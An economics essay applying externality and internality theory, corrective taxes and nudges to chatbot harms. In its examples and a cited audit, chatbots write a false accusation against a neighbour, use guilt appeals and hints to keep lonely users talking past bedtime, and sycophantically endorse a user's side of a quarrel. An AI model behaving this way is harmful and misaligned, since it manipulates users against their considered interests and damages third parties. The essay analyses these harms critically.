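# Internalities and Externalities in Preference Satisfaction

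## Harm to others and harm to oneself

Economists use the terms "externality" and "internality" for two kinds of cost or benefit that a person fails to fully account for when making a choice. An externality falls on someone who had no part in the choice, and the chooser does not pay for it. An internality falls on the chooser, who ignores or underweights it when choosing. Both ideas are decades older than chatbots but apply to them fairly easily.

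A user who has fallen out with a neighbour asks a chatbot for help with a letter to the landlord, accusing the neighbour of a theft that the user knows never happened. The chatbot writes a persuasive letter that delights the user, and the neighbour may lose a home. Another user is lonely and meant to be in bed by eleven. Whenever she starts to say goodnight, the chatbot asks another question or hints that there is more to tell, and she is still typing at three in the morning with work at nine. Both users would probably have given the chatbot a good rating at the time. The neighbour is a third party, meaning someone who is affected by an exchange between a user and an AI system but is neither the user nor the provider. In the late-night case, the harm falls on the user herself, some hours later.

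### Costs that fall on other people

A. C. Pigou's *The Economics of Welfare* (1920) described the standard case. Person A provides a service to person B, who pays for it, and A "incidentally also renders services or disservices to other persons". A cannot collect payment for these services, and the people who suffer the disservices cannot make A compensate them. Factory smoke was one of Pigou's examples. It damages buildings and vegetables, makes washing and cleaning more expensive, and forces people to buy extra artificial light. The factory owner pays for none of this, so another pound invested in the factory brings the owner more than it brings society, and owners invest too much. Lighthouses have the opposite problem. They guide ships that pay no toll, so private investors have too little reason to build them.

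The condition about payment matters because compensation can remove an externality even when the damage continues. When one landowner's game reserve sends rabbits over a neighbour's fields, the neighbour suffers an uncharged loss. If the two are landlord and tenant, Pigou observed, an adjustment of the rent can compensate for the damage, and there is then no externality. In the case of the false accusation, there is no such adjustment. The company provides a service to the user, and the accused neighbour bears a loss that neither of them covers. The harm is incidental to the company's business even though the user intends it.

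Economists usually measure an externality by what people would pay to avoid it. In an example from Bryan Caplan's encyclopedia entry for Econlib, if a thousand people would each pay ten dollars for cleaner air, the pollution's externality is ten thousand dollars, and if nobody minds dirty air, there is none. Caplan points out that if most people found Darwinism offensive, the same reasoning would justify a tax on Darwinian expression. Whether something harms third parties therefore depends partly on what they dislike, and economists rely on some prior sense of people's rights to limit what counts as a harm.

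Medema (2020), in *“Exceptional and Unimportant”?*, found that economists all but ignored externalities for three decades after Pigou, then revived them in the 1950s, mainly as a technical obstacle to proofs that competitive markets are efficient. Many economists nevertheless trace an unbroken "Pigovian tradition" from 1920 to the present.

### Costs that fall on the chooser

The concept of an internality applies this reasoning within a single person. Herrnstein, Loewenstein and colleagues (1993), in *Utility Maximization and Melioration*, described it as a "within-person externality", which occurs when someone ignores or underweighs a consequence of their behaviour for themselves. They were interested in melioration, their term for the habit of choosing whichever option yields more at the moment, without regard to how the choice changes what the options will yield later.

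Their example is a person who lives on hamburger and caviar, both free. Hamburger tastes the same however often the person eats it, but caviar quickly becomes less enjoyable with repetition. Someone who took this into account would ration caviar so that it always remained more enjoyable than hamburger. A meliorator eats caviar whenever it is the better of the two, until it is no better than hamburger. To illustrate the loss with invented numbers, suppose a hamburger meal always gives 10 units of enjoyment, and a caviar meal gives 30 minus 40 times the share of recent meals that were caviar. The best plan is to eat caviar at one meal in four. Each caviar meal then gives 20 units, and the average over all meals is 12.5. The meliorator ends up eating caviar at every second meal, where it gives 10 units, so the average is 10, the same as from eating only hamburger.

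Herrnstein and colleagues wrote the same point as a condition on the first of two periods. Let U₁ and U₂ be enjoyment in the two periods, C₁ and H₁ the amounts of caviar and hamburger eaten in the first, and p and q their prices (the formal version drops the assumption that the food is free). The person divides spending so that

(∂U₁/∂C₁ + μ · ∂U₂/∂C₁) / p = (∂U₁/∂H₁) / q

The term ∂U₁/∂C₁ is the enjoyment that a little more caviar adds now, and ∂U₂/∂C₁ is its effect on later enjoyment, which here is negative. The weight μ, between 0 and 1, is the share of that later effect that the person takes into account. A person with μ = 1 counts all of it and gets the most enjoyment from the two periods combined, while a person with μ = 0 ignores it and meliorates. When μ is below 1, the internality is the uncounted share of the later effect, 1 − μ. If the later effect is zero, μ makes no difference,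 which is why people can look perfectly rational in one setting and not in another.

Herrnstein and colleagues describe an earlier experiment that put people in this position. Each of the 17 subjects had ten minutes to press either of two keys, earning two cents per press, and had to wait after each press before pressing again. Key 1 always gave a delay two seconds shorter than key 2, but both delays grew with the proportion of key-1 presses among the last ten. The best strategy was therefore to press key 2 every time, which kept all the delays short. Pressing key 1 every time gave the shorter delay at each choice but earned only 67% of what the best strategy earned. None of the subjects maximised their earnings. All but one pressed key 1 more often than key 2, and more than 40% chose it for at least nine in ten presses.

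In a later experiment, Herrnstein and colleagues tested whether people chose badly because they had not worked out the rule. They told one group of 12 explicitly that choosing one option repeatedly would speed up payment from both and that choosing the other would slow it down. This group chose the short-run option 40% of the time, compared with 86% in the group given no hint, so knowledge did help. Yet only three of the 12 came close to maximising. Some who had chosen badly could state a reasonable rule afterwards, and some said that the results of their own choices had made them doubt the instructions. The percentages will not carry over to other settings, because the groups were small, they played for about ten dollars, and people did much better when the reward was a coin of visible value instead of a shorter wait. The effect of delay probably does carry over. People meliorated more when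 their current payment depended on a longer run of past choices.

This result is worrying for habits whose costs build up slowly. The same paper describes the overworker, whose family life deteriorates until the office is more attractive than home, so the damage strengthens the habit that caused it. Similarly, a person who talks to a chatbot instead of friends could see those friendships weaken until the chatbot is the more attractive company.

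### Where internalities come from

The sources of internalities that matter most for what follows are addiction, present bias and the exploitation of cognitive biases. They overlap, and an evening spent on a phone can involve all three.

Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026), in *Digital addiction*, use an economic definition of addiction with two components. The first is habit formation, in which use today raises use tomorrow, and the second is a self-control problem, in which a person intends to cut down but does not when the time comes. Habit formation alone need not hurt anyone, since practising the piano is habit-forming too. The harm comes when a lapse of self-control raises use today and habit then raises later use. They estimate that self-control problems of this kind account for 31% of social media use among the American adults they studied.

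Present bias is the usual explanation for the lapse itself. O'Donoghue and Rabin (1999), in *Doing It Now or Later*, give the example of an unpleasant task that takes seven hours on April 1 or eight hours on April 15. Asked in February, almost everyone picks April 1. On the morning of April 1, most people would put it off. Ordinary impatience cannot explain the switch, because a person who discounts the future at a constant rate ranks the two dates the same way whenever anyone asks. O'Donoghue and Rabin use a formula with one extra parameter. If u(t) is a person's well-being in period t, then in period t the person acts to maximise

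U(t) = δᵗ · u(t) + β · [δᵗ⁺¹ · u(t+1) + δᵗ⁺² · u(t+2) + …]

Here δ is the ordinary discount factor, which reduces the weight of each later period a little more than the one before. The parameter β reduces the weight of all future periods by the same proportion. There is no present bias when β = 1, but when β is below 1, plans and later choices conflict.

Suppose another hour of late-night conversation gives the user 8 units of benefit tonight and, through tiredness, 10 units of harm tomorrow, and set δ to 1 for simplicity. In the afternoon both lie in the future, so β shrinks them equally and she plans to stop on time. At eleven the benefit is immediate and counts in full, but β still shrinks the harm. If β is 0.75, the harm feels like 7.5 and she stays, whereas if β is 0.94, it feels like 9.4 and she goes to bed. These values come from *A meta-analysis of quasi-hyperbolic discounting* (Cheung,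 Tymula and Wang, 2025), which pooled 86 studies and estimated β at about 0.94 for money and 0.75 for other rewards. Company and conversation belong with the non-monetary rewards, where the bias is stronger.

The effect of this bias depends largely on whether people foresee it. A naive chooser believes each night that tomorrow will be different. A sophisticated chooser foresees the bias and may look for a commitment device, such as a usage limit on an app, to restrict their own later choices. O'Donoghue and Rabin take the existence of Christmas savings clubs and alcohol clinics as evidence that some people are sophisticated, though they think most people are a mixture of the two. In their model, a sophisticated person can do worse than a naive one when the reward comes before the harm, because someone who expects to give in at midnight anyway has less reason to hold out at eleven.

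Sellers can also profit from their customers' naivety. DellaVigna and Malmendier (2006), in *Paying Not to Go to the Gym*, followed 7,752 members of three American health clubs. Members on a monthly contract of more than $70 went 4.3 times a month on average, so they paid over $17 a visit, when a ten-visit pass would have cost them $10 a visit. The leading explanation is that they overestimated their future self-control. The clubs could profit from this bias just by charging a flat fee, without having to create it.

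A conversational system can exploit a bias more directly, because it can respond at the moment of weakness. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) audited popular apps that offer artificial friends or partners. A language model played the user in 1,200 conversations, chatting briefly and then saying goodbye. In 37% of them, the app replied with an emotional tactic to prolong the conversation, such as a guilt appeal or a hint that there was more to see. In separate experiments with human participants, such replies raised engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times. The increase was driven by curiosity and anger rather than enjoyment, which makes this a clear case of an exploited bias.

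All of these cases depend on some standard by which the person chose badly. The usual standard is the considered preference, meaning what a person would choose when informed, unhurried and free of the bias in question. O'Donoghue and Rabin use a similar standard, judging welfare by how a fully informed person would want, in advance, to behave in the future. Whether outsiders can ever know a person's considered preference, and whether they should act on it, has long been disputed. By this standard, a risk that someone knows and accepts is not an internality, however large it is. Donald Marron, an economist writing for the Tax Policy Center, gives the example of people who understand the health risks of bacon and eat it anyway because they have decided the pleasure is worth it. Efficiency gives no reason to tax them. Similarly, a user who talks until three on a Friday, with nothing to do on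 Saturday and no regrets, has suffered no internality. This case is easy to misjudge because a user who does regret the late night may have talked for just as long.

### Sorting choices by the harm they do

A choice can involve an externality, an internality, both or neither.

| | No internality | Internality |
|---|---|---|
| **No externality** | Asking a chatbot for a recipe; staying up late to chat, knowing and accepting the tiredness | Chatting until three after resolving to stop at eleven |
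| **Externality** | Sending a false accusation that a chatbot helped to write; running a smoky factory at a profit | Drinking more than one meant to and driving home; sending a cruel message on a chatbot's encouragement and losing a friend |

The message to the friend is an example of the harm that sycophancy can do. Sycophancy is an AI system's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user more than the facts warrant. If a chatbot endorses the user's side of a quarrel, the friend is hurt despite having no part in the conversation, and the user loses a friendship that waiting to calm down would have saved. Social media may also harm both the user and others. Allcott and colleagues note that one person's overuse can lead peers to use it more.

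Some harms are hard to classify as harm to others or harm to oneself, and the oldest difficult case is harm to family members. Pigou's "crowning illustration" of an uncharged disservice was factory work by women around the time of childbirth, which he believed seriously damaged their children's health. The child is not a party to the employment contract, so the harm is external. But a mother who cares about her child already counts some of that harm as her own, and Pigou conceded that the family's poverty without her wage might be worse for the child than the work. When a parent gives too little weight to an effect on a child she loves, the loss is both an externality and an internality.

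Shared insurance also makes it harder to separate harm to oneself from harm to others. Marron observes that skin cancer from tanning beds raises the cost of health insurance, so everyone in the pool pays for part of what looks like harm to oneself. Even the direction of such effects can be uncertain. Caplan cites calculations in which smokers save others more money than they cost them, because they die sooner. It makes sense to count what others pay as an externality, and to count what the chooser pays as an internality only to the extent that the chooser neglected it. Caplan complains that defenders of drug prohibition often count an addict's own lost earnings among the costs to other people.

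O'Donoghue and Rabin, like most economists who model present bias, treat the person at each point in time as a separate agent with her own preferences. Taken literally, this would make the tired woman at her desk a third party to last night's conversation, and every internality would become an externality between selves. Economists still distinguish the two, mostly for practical reasons. A future self cannot complain or sue as the neighbour can. But a person can restrict her own later choices with a usage limit, and the neighbour has no such control over the user who writes the letter. The difference will matter for remedies such as the corrective tax, which is set to equal the harm that a choice causes and the chooser does not take into account.

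### How developers train AI systems on preferences

A chatbot's behaviour depends heavily on how its developers trained it, and most developers use some record of human preferences. An approval signal is any record of what people liked or did that developers use to train or select an AI system, such as ratings, comparisons, clicks or return visits. A preference-trained AI is one whose behaviour developers have adjusted to score well on an approval signal.

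OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company trains its models. Developers start with a model that has learned from a large body of text and train it further on examples of good answers. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers to a prompt, a set of reward signals scores them, and the developers update the model to make high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely.

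Much of the scoring goes back to paid raters. As Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explains, it is far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one, so a rater typically sees two answers to the same prompt and marks which is better, often on a scale from "much better" to "much worse". The winner need not be correct. It only has to beat the alternative on the screen. Since raters cannot read every answer that a model produces in training, developers use their comparisons to build a preference model, which predicts which of two outputs people prefer and then scores the outputs of another model. In a common version, the preference model gives each answer a score r, and the predicted probability that people prefer answer A to answer B is

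1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Two replies with equal scores are equally likely to be preferred, and a reply that leads by one point has about a 73% chance of being preferred. Anything that sways the raters affects the scores. Lambert lists sycophancy and a preference for long answers among the known biases of preference data, and reports a suggestion that the person who wrote the prompt should perhaps not judge the replies.

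Once a product has users, they become a second source of feedback. Many chatbots show thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, or sometimes two answers side by side. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), by Han, Chen and colleagues at Meta, argues that paid experts are a poor stand-in for real users. It describes training a model to predict which replies would receive a heart-shaped "Love" reaction, which users gave to only about 0.1% of messages. The paper notes that developers could equally use whether a person continues the conversation or comes back the next day. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes a commercial chatbot whose main training reward comes from a preference model. Other models, trained on real user interactions, predict how users will behave and add to that reward. Developers can also use usage data without training on it. OpenAI tests candidate models on a small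 share of users and looks at their ratings and usage patterns before deciding what to release.

Developers seldom train chatbots for approval alone. OpenAI's reward signals also cover correctness and safety, and Anthropic says that the later training of Claude Sonnet 5.5 aims at the values in a written constitution and that the data may include user feedback. A chatbot that keeps people up at night might therefore do so because of its initial training text, or because the company that runs it instructed it to. The term amplification therefore covers only cases where training on an approval signal makes a harm more frequent or larger than it would be in the same system without that training. Han and colleagues' experiment is suited to measuring this effect. They trained three versions of one model identically, except that the predicted "Love" reaction had a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3 in the reward,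 and randomly assigned users to the three versions.

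## How economic theory corrects each harm

People buy too much of a harmful good when the price they respond to is lower than its full cost. A tax can add the missing part to the price, and it is calculated the same way for externalities and internalities. But the tax benefits different people in each case, and some remedies that work well for one harm do nothing about the other.

### One diagram for both harms

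In *Should We Tax Sugar-Sweetened Beverages?*, Allcott, Lockwood and Taubinsky (2019) use one supply-and-demand diagram for both harms. The demand curve shows how much one person buys at each price, and therefore how much each further unit seems worth to her. A second line runs below it at a constant distance b. If the good harms outsiders, b is the harm per unit, and the lower line shows what each unit is worth after subtracting that harm. If the buyer is making a mistake, b is the harm to herself that she ignores per unit, and the lower line is the demand she would have without the mistake. She buys until the demand curve meets the price, though ideally she would stop earlier, where the lower line meets it.

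For example, suppose a person demands 10 − p units at price p, and each unit costs 4 to make. If sellers charge 4, she buys 6 units. If each unit also carries an ignored cost of 2, the full cost is 6 and the right quantity is 4. The fifth and sixth units seem worth between 4 and 6 to her but cost 6 each, so buying them wastes ½ × 2 × 2 = 2.

A tax of 2 raises the price to 6 and cuts her purchases to 4 units, so she pays the government 8 in tax. She also gives up two units that she expected to be worth 2 more in total than their pre-tax price. Giving them up avoids the ignored cost of 2 per unit, or 4 in all. The tax payment is a transfer, so the net gain is 4 − 2 = 2.

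If the harm is an externality, outsiders receive that 4, and the buyer is 2 worse off even if the government returns the 8 she paid in tax as a lump sum. If the harm is an internality, the buyer receives the 4 herself, so she is 2 better off once her tax is returned, and the tax is worthwhile even though it helps nobody else. Some people may gain even without a refund. Farhi and Gabaix, in *Optimal Taxation with Behavioral Agents*, give the example of a pack-a-day smoker who would be 47 cents a day better off after a one-dollar price rise.

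Poorer people pay more of a tax on cigarettes or soft drinks if they buy more of these goods, which is why a common objection to such taxes is that they fall hardest on the poor. But if the harm is an internality, poorer people also receive more of the benefit, and Allcott and colleagues argue that this can offset part or all of the cost. The offset depends on how much people cut back, because those who hardly change what they buy pay the tax and get little benefit.

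### The corrective-tax rule

The general rule is that the best tax on a unit equals the external harm it does plus the average mistake of the people who respond to the tax. As a formula,

t = e + (s₁b₁ + s₂b₂ + …) / (s₁ + s₂ + …)

Here e is the external harm per unit, b₁ is the monetary value of the first person's mistake per unit, and s₁ is how many fewer units that person buys when the price rises by 1. The average gives more weight to people who respond strongly because a tax does good or harm only through the purchases it changes. Someone who buys the same amount at any price makes the same mistake after the tax as before.

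Allcott, Lockwood and Taubinsky (2019), in *Regressive Sin Taxes, with an Application to the Optimal Soda Tax*, trace this rule to Pigou and to a 1973 paper by Peter Diamond. They point out that it treats a dollar as equally valuable to rich and poor, which few governments do. The rule also assumes that buyers notice the tax. Farhi and Gabaix show that if buyers act as though the tax were half its true size, it has to be twice as large to have the same effect.

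Suppose two people, A and B, each demand 10 − p units of a good at price p, and the good sells at its cost of 4 per unit. If each unit harms outsiders by 2, each person buys two units too many, which creates a loss of 2 per person and 4 in total. A tax of 2 per unit eliminates this loss.

Suppose instead that nobody else is harmed, but A overvalues each unit by 4 while B makes no mistake. A would buy only 2 units if she valued them correctly, but she buys 6. The loss is ½ × 4 × 4 = 8, all of it A's. The average mistake is 2, and A and B respond equally to price, so the best uniform tax is again 2. Both now buy 4 units, which is 2 too many for A and 2 too few for B. Each error causes a loss of 2, so a total loss of 4 remains. A higher tax would help A but hurt B by more, and a lower tax would help B but hurt A by more. Information that corrected A's mistake would remove the whole loss of 8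 without changing what B buys.

In the version where every unit harms outsiders, information would not change how much A and B buy unless they care about those outsiders. Both already know what the good is worth to them, and a selfish buyer has no reason to buy less after learning about other people's losses.

The uniform tax fails here because A and B differ, and it fails for the same reason when external harms are unequal. If each of A's units harmed outsiders by 4 and B's units did no harm, the loss without a tax would again be 8, and the best uniform tax, 2, would still leave a loss of 4. Farhi and Gabaix show more generally that when buyers respond equally to price, the remaining loss per person is half the variance of the harms or mistakes, multiplied by the response to price. Some external harms are nearly uniform, such as those from carbon dioxide, since a ton warms the planet equally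 whoever emits it, but mistakes rarely are because they depend on the person.

The harms from chatbots, both to users and to other people, probably vary a great deal. Most letters to landlords contain no false accusations, and many late-night conversations are not regretted. A flat charge per conversation would therefore mostly discourage harmless use.

The problem is worse if the people who make the mistake also respond least to price. If A responded only a third as much as B, her mistake would get a quarter of the weight and the best tax would fall from 2 to 1. If she did not respond at all, any tax would only push B away from units worth buying. Allcott, Mullainathan and Taubinsky (2012), in *Externalities, Internalities, and the Targeting of Energy Policy*, warn that a tax can then lower welfare even though the average person buys too much and the tax reduces purchases. They think this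 is quite plausible for addictive goods. It could also happen with energy subsidies, because people who do not know what their appliances cost to run may not know about the rebates either.

### Goods that do both kinds of harm

Cars that use a lot of fuel can involve both problems. Burning the fuel harms other people, and some buyers may give too little weight to what they will spend on it. Allcott and colleagues assume that buyers make this mistake, though they note that the evidence is mixed. In one review of 25 studies of car buyers, 12 suggested that people undervalue fuel costs, five that they overvalue them, and eight that they value them about correctly.

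If pollution were the only problem, a fuel tax equal to the harm would be enough, and a subsidy for efficient cars would be a poor substitute because people would still drive too much. When buyers also undervalue fuel costs, a government could raise the fuel tax until they chose the right cars, but they would then drive too little because the tax on each trip would exceed the harm from its pollution. Allcott and colleagues therefore recommend a fuel tax aimed mainly at the pollution and a subsidy for efficient cars aimed mainly at the undervaluation. In their simulation of the American car market, the best subsidy raised the price of a car that does 20 miles per gallon by about $800 relative to one that does 25.

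A tax aimed at one harm can also reduce the other. In the same simulation, raising the energy tax by the estimated climate damage made consumers better off by $6.90 for each metric ton of carbon dioxide avoided, not counting the climate benefit. The tax pushed people towards cars they would have preferred if they had paid attention to fuel costs. If buyers overvalued fuel savings instead, the same tax would make their mistake worse.

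Suppose the two-person example has both harms: A overvalues each unit by 4, and every unit causes 2 of harm to outsiders. With no policy, the loss is 20. The best tax alone is 4, which leaves a loss of 4 because A and B need different corrections. Information alone also leaves a loss of 4, because both people still ignore the harm to outsiders. Information plus a tax of 2 removes the loss.

Taxes also encourage people to avoid what is taxed, which may not be the harm itself. *Cigarette Taxes with Endogenous Addictiveness* (Calcott and Petkov, 2014) models a tax on each cigarette. Manufacturers can respond by putting more nicotine in each one, and smokers by inhaling more deeply. Total nicotine use still falls in the model, so some tax remains worthwhile, but the tax should be lower than if addictiveness were fixed. People can also avoid a tax by shopping across a border or switching to an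 untaxed product that does similar harm.

### Other instruments

The table shows how much loss remains in the two-person example under different remedies. In the first column, every unit harms outsiders by 2, and in the second column, A overvalues each unit by 4 and nobody else is harmed.

| Remedy | Harm to outsiders | A's mistake |
|---|---|---|
| No policy | 4 | 8 |
| Tax of 2 per unit | 0 | 4 |
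| Bargaining between buyers and outsiders | 0 | 8 |
| Seller liable for the harm | 0 | 4 |
| Information that cures A's mistake | 4 | 0 |
| Default of two units, which only a mistaken buyer accepts | 4 | 0 |
| Commitment device, if A foresees her mistake | 4 | 0 |
| Cap of four units each | 0 | 4 |
| Complete ban | 16 | 20 |

These figures are based on the assumptions that each remedy works as intended and costs nothing to run. In practice, the choice of remedy often depends on which assumption is closest to the truth.

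**Bargaining.** Ronald Coase argued in 1960 that the people affected by an externality can sometimes settle it themselves. Suppose a buyer takes 6 units and outsiders have no legal right to stop it. Cutting back to 4 units would reduce the outsiders' harm by 4 and the buyer's net benefit by 2, so both sides gain if the outsiders pay the buyer between 2 and 4 to cut back. If the outsiders instead have a legal right to be free of the harm, the buyer has to pay them. Four units harm them by 8 in total and are worth 16 to the buyer after the purchase price, so both sides gain from any payment between 8 and 16. The buyer ends up with 4 units in either case, but who pays depends on the law.

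Helbling (2017), in *Externalities*, lists the conditions for such deals. Property rights must be clear, transaction costs must be low, and there must be no uncertainty or relevant information that only one side has. For example, a polluter's promise is worth little if nobody can check it. The false-accusation case does not meet these conditions, because the neighbour does not know that anyone is writing the letter. Climate change does not meet them either, because billions of people would have to take part. Bargaining with outsiders would not correct A's mistake, because no outsider would gain from correcting it. Whether A's present and future selves could strike a deal is a separate question.

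**Liability.** A court can make someone who causes harm pay for it afterwards. If sellers have to pay outsiders 2 for every unit, they add 2 to the price and buyers respond as they would to a tax. Liability does better than a uniform tax when external harms are unequal, because it can charge only those who do damage. It also gives a company a reason to make its product safer. But the victims have to know what happened to them, prove it, and find someone who can pay. If the harm is small and spread over many people, each victim may have too little to gain from suing.

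Liability to the customer is harder to apply than liability to the neighbour, because A chose to buy the good and courts are often reluctant to compensate people for risks they accepted. A court would have to decide whether she had really accepted them, a question that doesn't arise for the neighbour, who plainly accepted none. If sellers did have to pay A 4 for each unit but could not tell her from B, they would add the average payment of 2 to everyone's price. Purchases would be the same as under the tax, but A would receive compensation.

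**Information.** The obvious remedy for a factual mistake is to tell people what they have misunderstood. This helps less with a lapse of self-control, because the woman typing at three in the morning already knows she has work at nine. Herrnstein and colleagues' subjects also kept making costly choices after hearing how the rewards worked.

Information may also reach the wrong people. *When do "Nudges" Increase Welfare?* (Allcott, Cohen and colleagues, 2022) describes a market for sugary drinks in which inattentive people drink too much and "health nuts" already choose well. If the inattentive ignore a warning label and the health nuts overreact to it, average consumption falls, but no one is better off and the health nuts are worse off. In the two-person example, a label that A ignores and that makes B buy two units too few would raise the loss from 8 to 10.

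Researchers tested labels in two online experiments, one about leasing cars and one in which participants could receive the drinks they chose. The labels shifted demand away from inefficient cars and sugary drinks. But the effects of the car labels were unrelated to how mistaken people were, and the drink labels had more effect on people who made smaller mistakes. Both sets of labels made people's errors more unequal, and the estimates implied that adding either to a market that already had the best possible tax would reduce welfare. The car choices were hypothetical, and the researchers doubt that their exact figures apply elsewhere.

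Correcting a mistake can do harm if a tax already accounts for it. Suppose A and B both overvalue each unit by 2. A tax of 2 then gives the ideal result for both. If a label corrects only A's mistake, she still faces the tax, buys two units too few, and loses 2. The government would need to reduce the tax as people learned, and even then one rate could not suit both A and B.

**Defaults.** A default is what happens when a person makes no active choice. An app could end conversations at eleven unless the user had asked for longer hours. This helps someone who stays on too long through inattention, and someone who wants to stay up can easily change the setting. Economists call such policies asymmetric paternalism, because they aim to help people who are making mistakes while barely affecting everyone else. Defaults are much less promising against externalities, because people who benefit from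 harming others have a good reason to switch them off. The user who wants the false letter will do so immediately.

**Commitment devices.** Calcott and Petkov observe that the internality case for taxing cigarettes would be much weaker if smokers could reliably restrict their own later choices. But naive people, who have the most to gain from such restrictions, do not see the need for them. Few people would pay for a device that restricted them for a stranger's benefit, so a usage limit is a plausible remedy for a user's own late nights but a poor one for false accusations against others.

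**Caps and bans.** A limit of four units per person works exactly as well as the tax in both versions of the example. A uniform limit generally works less well when people have different needs, because it stops those who value the good highly from buying more. Taxes become less effective when harms or mistakes vary, or when some people notice the tax more than others. According to Farhi and Gabaix, limits are better if harms and mistakes vary enough compared with how much people ought to consume. Limits also do better when people respond strongly to price, since a wrong price then causes larger errors in how much they buy.

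A complete ban is much cruder because it spares A a purchase that makes her 6 worse off overall but also takes away the 18 that B gains from buying correctly. Banning the good for everyone would be justified only if the harm exceeded the benefit of even the first unit, which here means an external harm of at least 6 per unit. A ban makes more sense when it can single out the harmful use. For example, a ban on false accusations in letters, unlike a ban on all letters, would barely affect honest letter writers.

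### Nudges against taxes

Labels, reminders and defaults are all nudges, meaning policies that change behaviour without changing prices or removing options. Governments like them because they are cheap and rarely provoke the opposition that taxes do. List, Rodemeier and colleagues (2023), in *Judging Nudging*, derived a simple test of when they are also better. If nudges really correct mistakes, they beat taxes when the standard deviation of people's mistakes is larger than the average external harm. (The standard deviation measures how far people typically are from the average, and here it gives more weight to those who respond to price.)

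This fits the version of the example with both harms. The mistakes, 4 for A and 0 for B, have a standard deviation of 2, equal to the external harm, and the tax and the information did equally well. A larger external harm would favour the tax, and a smaller one would favour information. This is because a tax can correct for the average mistake but not for differences between people, while a nudge of this kind can correct for both but does not address the external harm.

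*The Value of Behavioral Policies* (List, Rodemeier and colleagues, 2026) applies this reasoning to 1,289 estimates from 610 studies of electricity, water, alcohol, cigarettes and flu vaccination. It calculates the price change that would have the same effect as the average nudge in each market. For electricity, nudges reduced consumption by 4.75%, about as much as an 11% tax would. Nudges achieved more per dollar than taxes or subsidies in all five markets.

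Taxes or subsidies still produced larger total gains than nudges in four of the five markets, with cigarettes the exception. The best electricity tax produced an estimated gain of $744 per household per year, against $104 for the nudge, because the external harm was large and the nudge could change behaviour only a little. Adding a second instrument to the better one usually brought little further benefit.

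These estimates depend heavily on the assumption that a nudge's whole effect is to correct a mistake. List and colleagues did not measure people's mistakes separately but inferred them from how strongly people responded to nudges. If nudges correct only part of a mistake, the true mistakes are larger and a tax could do more good. They therefore repeated the calculation assuming that nudges correct 44% of the mistake for electricity and water and 17% for the three health markets. Price instruments then did better in all five markets. So the finding that nudges are cheap looks secure, but the evidence that they can replace taxes is weak even for cigarettes, where nudges had seemed to do better.

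The case for nudges is stronger when a government wants to help the people who are making the mistake. A tax improves their choices but also takes their money. Farhi and Gabaix show that a well-targeted nudge is better in this case, because it can correct the same mistake without taking their money. This argument applies only to internalities, because there is less reason to avoid taxing buyers who harm other people.

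### Why competition removes neither harm

Competition can fail to protect customers from exploitation, because a more honest company that offers a better deal may not win them over. Gabaix and Laibson explain why in *Shrouded Attributes, Consumer Myopia, and Information Suppression in Competitive Markets*, which considers products with expensive extras that some customers overlook, such as printers that need ink.

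Suppose a printer costs 100 to make, and half of all customers are naive and will later buy overpriced ink that earns the seller a profit of 40. The others are sophisticated and buy their ink elsewhere, which takes trouble they would pay 5 to avoid. The average customer brings in 20 of ink profit, so competition pushes the price of the printer down to 80, where sellers make no profit overall. Not counting the normal cost of ink, naive customers pay 120 in all, and sophisticated ones pay 80, or 85 counting the extra trouble.

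An honest rival could offer a printer for 100 with ink at cost and explain to everyone how the other companies make their money. Naive customers would learn that they have been paying 120 for something they could get for 100. But they would also learn that they could pay only 85 by buying the cheap printer and avoiding the expensive ink, so the rival would lose them to its competitors. Gabaix and Laibson call this the "curse of debiasing". It requires a good substitute for the overpriced extra. If there were no other ink to buy, informed customers would prefer the honest printer. Where the curse applies, the overpricing can survive in a very competitive market, even when advertising is free, because no company gains by ending it and sophisticated customers benefit from it.

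Similarly, a competitor whose chatbot ends conversations at a sensible hour might warn a user that a popular free chatbot keeps people up late. If she then set a timer and went on using the popular one, the competitor would gain nothing from the warning.

Paul Heidhues and Botond Kőszegi reached a related conclusion about credit in 2010. In their model, lenders compete by offering loans that are cheap for borrowers who repay on schedule and very expensive for those who fall behind. Borrowers who overestimate their self-control expect to repay on time, so they ignore the penalties, borrow too much and end up paying them. Competition improves the terms for repaying on time but not the penalties. Calcott and Petkov note that contracts committing customers to a pricing plan are common for credit and utilities, though unlikely to matter much for cigarettes.

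Competition fails to remove externalities for a simpler reason, which is that selfish buyers won't pay more to protect outsiders. Suppose a manufacturer in the two-person example could prevent all the harm to outsiders by spending 1 more per unit. This would be well worth doing, since each unit does 2 of harm, but the manufacturer would have to charge 5 while its competitors charged 4, and it would lose its buyers to them. Competition can even make the harm worse by keeping prices low. A monopolist in the same market would charge 7 and sell each person 3 units, which is closer to the ideal of 4 than the 6 they buy under competition.

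Customers who notice an internality can punish the company for it. Some of those who regret their late nights will cancel their subscriptions, and a company that expects this has a reason to limit the harm. But the falsely accused neighbour has no subscription to cancel, and the customer who harmed him may be very satisfied with the service.

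## Whether harm to oneself should be corrected

The corrective-tax formula adds the harm that buyers do to others to the harm they do to themselves, so a government that applied it would treat both as equally good reasons to intervene. John Stuart Mill rejected this view in *On Liberty* (1859). Society may compel an adult in order to prevent harm to others, he wrote, but "His own good, either physical or moral, is not a sufficient warrant." By this rule, a court may punish the user who sends the landlord a false accusation. Other people may reason or plead with the woman at her keyboard, but they may not force her to go to bed.

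Mill's rule against coercing people for their own good no longer applies if each moment's self is a separate person, because someone who harms her later self is then harming somebody else. Whitman (2006), in *Against the New Paternalism*, sums up the position of economists who argue this way as "You know what's best for you, and we'll make you do it." He accepts the divided self for the sake of argument, but he objects that these economists compare it to a factory and its neighbours while ignoring Ronald Coase's analysis of such conflicts.

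### Which self to side with

Whitman's main objection is that harm between a person's present and future selves runs in both directions. Closing an airport spares the neighbours its noise but harms the airport and its passengers, so the noise alone does not prove that the airport should close. Similarly, stopping a smoker protects her later health but reduces her present pleasure. People can also plan too strictly. Whitman mentions misers and workaholics, who neglect the present for long-term aims, and mischievously suggests that governments might tax weight-loss clinics.

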